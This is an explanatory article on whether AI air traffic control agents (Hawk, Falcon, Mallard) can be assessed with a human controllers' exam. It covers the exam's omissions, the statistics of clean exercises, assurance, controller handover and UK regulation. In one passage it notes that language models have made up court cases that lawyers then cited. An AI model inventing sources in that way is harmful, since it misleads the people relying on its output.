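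Carvell and colleagues also argue that academic researchers simplify air traffic control to suit their algorithms, and that good controlling is hard to reduce to numbers. They use the exam partly because it restores some of what the simplified versions omit. For example, an agent trained to minimise delay in a simulator with no neighbouring sectors might never have to deliver an aircraft at an agreed level, which is a large part of an en route controller's work.

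The written reports also help developers more than a score does. After the assessor remarked that Hawk's plans seemed short-term, the developers changed its logic to identify conflicts earlier. Learning that Hawk was at Master Plan level 4 would not help anyone improve it.

However, the exam favours agents that control traffic the way its graders do. Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling partly because its rules came from experts, so instructors recognised its techniques. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Unfamiliar technique is a drawback if a controller has to supervise the agent or take over from it, because the controller will find it harder to predict what the agent will do. An unusual but safe route matters less when nobody is supervising, and the exam may then penalise an agent for controlling traffic better than the instructors do.

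NATS also has an interest in the outcome because it helps to develop the agents, runs the college and supplied the instructors. The instructors have shown no sign of leniency so far, since they failed both agents, but an authority would probably still want outside examiners before relying on a pass.

### What an exam for people takes for granted

A short driving test supports a broad conclusion about a person because almost everyone who can drive around a town also has abilities the examiner doesn't check, such as recognising a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. An AI agent may pass the same test without those other abilities. Carvell and colleagues cite language models' results on the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam as precedents for testing machines this way, but the bar exam also illustrates the problem. People who pass it rarely invent court cases by accident, whereas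 language models have made up cases that lawyers then cited in briefs.

The adapted exam removes some of the tasks that would reveal such gaps. The simulator transmits instructions as text from a fixed list, so the agent doesn't have to notice that a pilot has read back the wrong level. The agent can also instruct several aircraft at once, which is impossible on a radio frequency. Exit levels are agreed in advance, and the simulator updates the flight strips automatically. Developers can switch off the wind if an agent can't handle it. Aircraft without a working transponder appear as if they had one.

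Because of these omissions, a pass by an agent would cover less than a pass by a trainee, though each omission is reasonable in an early research test because it lets developers concentrate on keeping aircraft apart. For example, an agent could pass all three exercises without ever encountering an aircraft that acknowledges a left turn and then turns right. A trainee would see this on the radar, call the pilot again and perhaps move the other aircraft. Hawk would need a rule that recognises the situation. Falcon would presumably calculate a new plan from the aircraft's new position, but that plan might also rely on the pilot turning left.

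Examiners could add such cases only if they thought of them first. They know from experience which mistakes trainees make, but they have much less experience of software's mistakes, and a new kind of agent may make different ones. The missing orbit is a mild example, since a trainee who knew the manoeuvre would probably have tried it.

AI agents also differ from human controllers because they can be copied. A licensed controller's blind spot affects the sector where that controller is working. If a provider installs the same agent in 20 sectors, all 20 have the same blind spot, and a rare kind of weather could cause errors in all of them on the same afternoon. The licensing standard for humans does not need to cover this risk, because no two controllers are identical.

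### How many exercises would be enough?

The calculation for testing a learned conflict detector also applies to exams. If an agent completes n exercises without a loss of separation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of a loss per exercise is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With three exercises the approximation is too rough, and the exact answer is 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63. So Falcon's three clean exercises are compatible with an agent that loses separation in almost two exercises out of three. The count alone is very weak evidence, but watching how Falcon worked gave the examiners good reasons to think it was better than that.

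The table applies the rule to stronger claims, assuming that no failure occurs in any of the tests.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean hours needed | Half-hour exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 10 hours | 30 | 60 |
| Less than one in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Less than one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 600,000 |

An instructor who watched exercises for 1,500 hours a year would need two years for the second row and 200 years for the third. A computer can run exercises without an instructor, but an automatic score must then replace the instructor's judgement, and the obvious score would have passed both agents. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop better numerical measures, check them against expert opinion, and release an open sector with ready-made and automatically generated exercises.

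Running 30 exercises automatically 20,000 times each, with small changes in the wind, would produce 600,000 runs that test 30 situations very thoroughly but leave all others untested.

An exam can support claims about poor technique, including the safety errors that examiners saw, with far fewer exercises than it would need for claims about accidents. If Hawk's six failures to ensure separation all came from one 90-minute round, the rate was four an hour, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 9 an hour. Showing that a new version had cut this to less than one in ten hours would take 60 exercises without such a failure, which a training college could manage.

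The exam only has to show that a human trainee is ready for the next stage of training, and NATS doesn't infer the trainee's accident rate from it. A trainee who passes takes more courses and then handles live traffic beside an instructor who can step in. An agent would need later stages too, and nobody has yet designed all of them.

### Software, data and handover

An agent that passed the exam would still need most of the usual assurance work. Hawk is the easier agent to assure, because engineers can trace its rules to requirements and measure which rules the tests have exercised. Falcon's code is also conventional, but its answer depends on a search that may not find a good plan in the time available. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would also raise the problems with rewards and simulators that ED-324 does not yet cover. For all three, each revision is in effect a new candidate,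 so the examiners would have to repeat the whole exam. A trainee who learns to meet exit levels is unlikely to forget how to turn an aircraft, but a change to one of Hawk's rules could interfere with another.

Evidence on data has to cover both the simulator and the live feed. For the simulator, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out how to argue that a digital twin matches the real airspace closely enough for its purpose. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined trial, covers some of the questions about the live feed. In the trial, a frozen agent that has passed the exam recommends clearances to a controller in one London sector. The agent trained on complete, clean data, but live radar and flight plan data can be late or missing, which could make its recommendations unreliable without any obvious sign to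 the controller.

In the exam the agent controls traffic alone, but in the imagined trial it would advise a human controller, who might accept a bad recommendation. The developers would therefore have to test the controller and the agent together, for example by planting errors in the agent's recommendations, even if the agent had performed well alone.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, Project Bluebird's newest agent, which works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic. If it finds a conflict, it tries a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft to outer lanes or having one descend, and simulates all the traffic again after each. If a remedy causes another conflict, Mallard tries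 to resolve that too, up to three steps deep. With five remedies at each step, it has to check at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 revised plans.

Mallard's design addresses the weakness the examiners found in Hawk and Falcon. For each plan, Mallard also simulates 15 minutes in which aircraft receive no further instructions, and it should reject the plan if they would come too close to each other. This is a reasonable way to implement "ensuring separation" in software, although it depends on the simulation being accurate.

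If all the plans fail, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. The controller then has little warning to deal with a problem the agent could not solve, while both aircraft are already changing level and may have to pass through occupied levels. Kent and colleagues count any use of this fallback as a failure in their tests, which seems right, but they have not tested whether a controller could take over. Mallard has not yet been tested on the full exam, and the evidence so far consists of encouraging reviews by controllers and early tests on a few of the simpler exercises.

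A trial with live data could supply some of the missing evidence. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time aircraft data while controllers handled the actual traffic. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two awards for the project but no results from such a trial.

Running the agent continuously in one sector for a year would provide 8,760 hours of data, far more than any exam. But pilots would not receive the agent's instructions. If the agent proposed a left turn and the controller chose a climb, the traffic would develop from the climb, and the researchers would not see the effect of the left turn. They could judge each proposal as it appeared or simulate its effects in the digital twin, but they could not credit the agent with a year without a loss of separation.

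### What UK regulators have published

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates controller training, but it has approved the Basic course only for training people. NATS itself adapted the exam for software, and an agent that passed would gain no licence or legal status.

The CAA's own publications on AI are still general. *Building Trust in AI* (2024) sets out five principles for AI and autonomy, and the CAA published a strategy late the same year. A short CAA summary requires clear lines of responsibility for AI-based operations and ways for users to challenge AI decisions. One of its examples is clear documentation of how a system recommends air traffic routes. These principles would apply to Mallard or Hawk, but they don't specify how many exercises an agent must pass or how a controller should take over from it. The case study of the imagined trial concludes that there is no established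 route for approving reinforcement learning agents in safety-critical air traffic control.

In February 2026 the CAA's chair, Stephen Hillier, wrote to three government ministers that the authority would apply its existing rules to AI by looking at outcomes, and would add guidance to reduce uncertainty. In the letter, *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), he promised initial guidance in early 2027 for each of the authority's functions "as appropriate". To prepare, the CAA is mapping where the industry uses AI and looking for gaps and overlaps in the rules.

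An outcome-based approach could accommodate a competence exam more easily than a scheme that starts from levels of automation, because the exam measures a kind of outcome. The CAA would still have to decide what a pass is evidence of. Carvell and colleagues intend to discuss more formal assurance frameworks with the regulator, and will have to do so before any of their agents has passed the exam.
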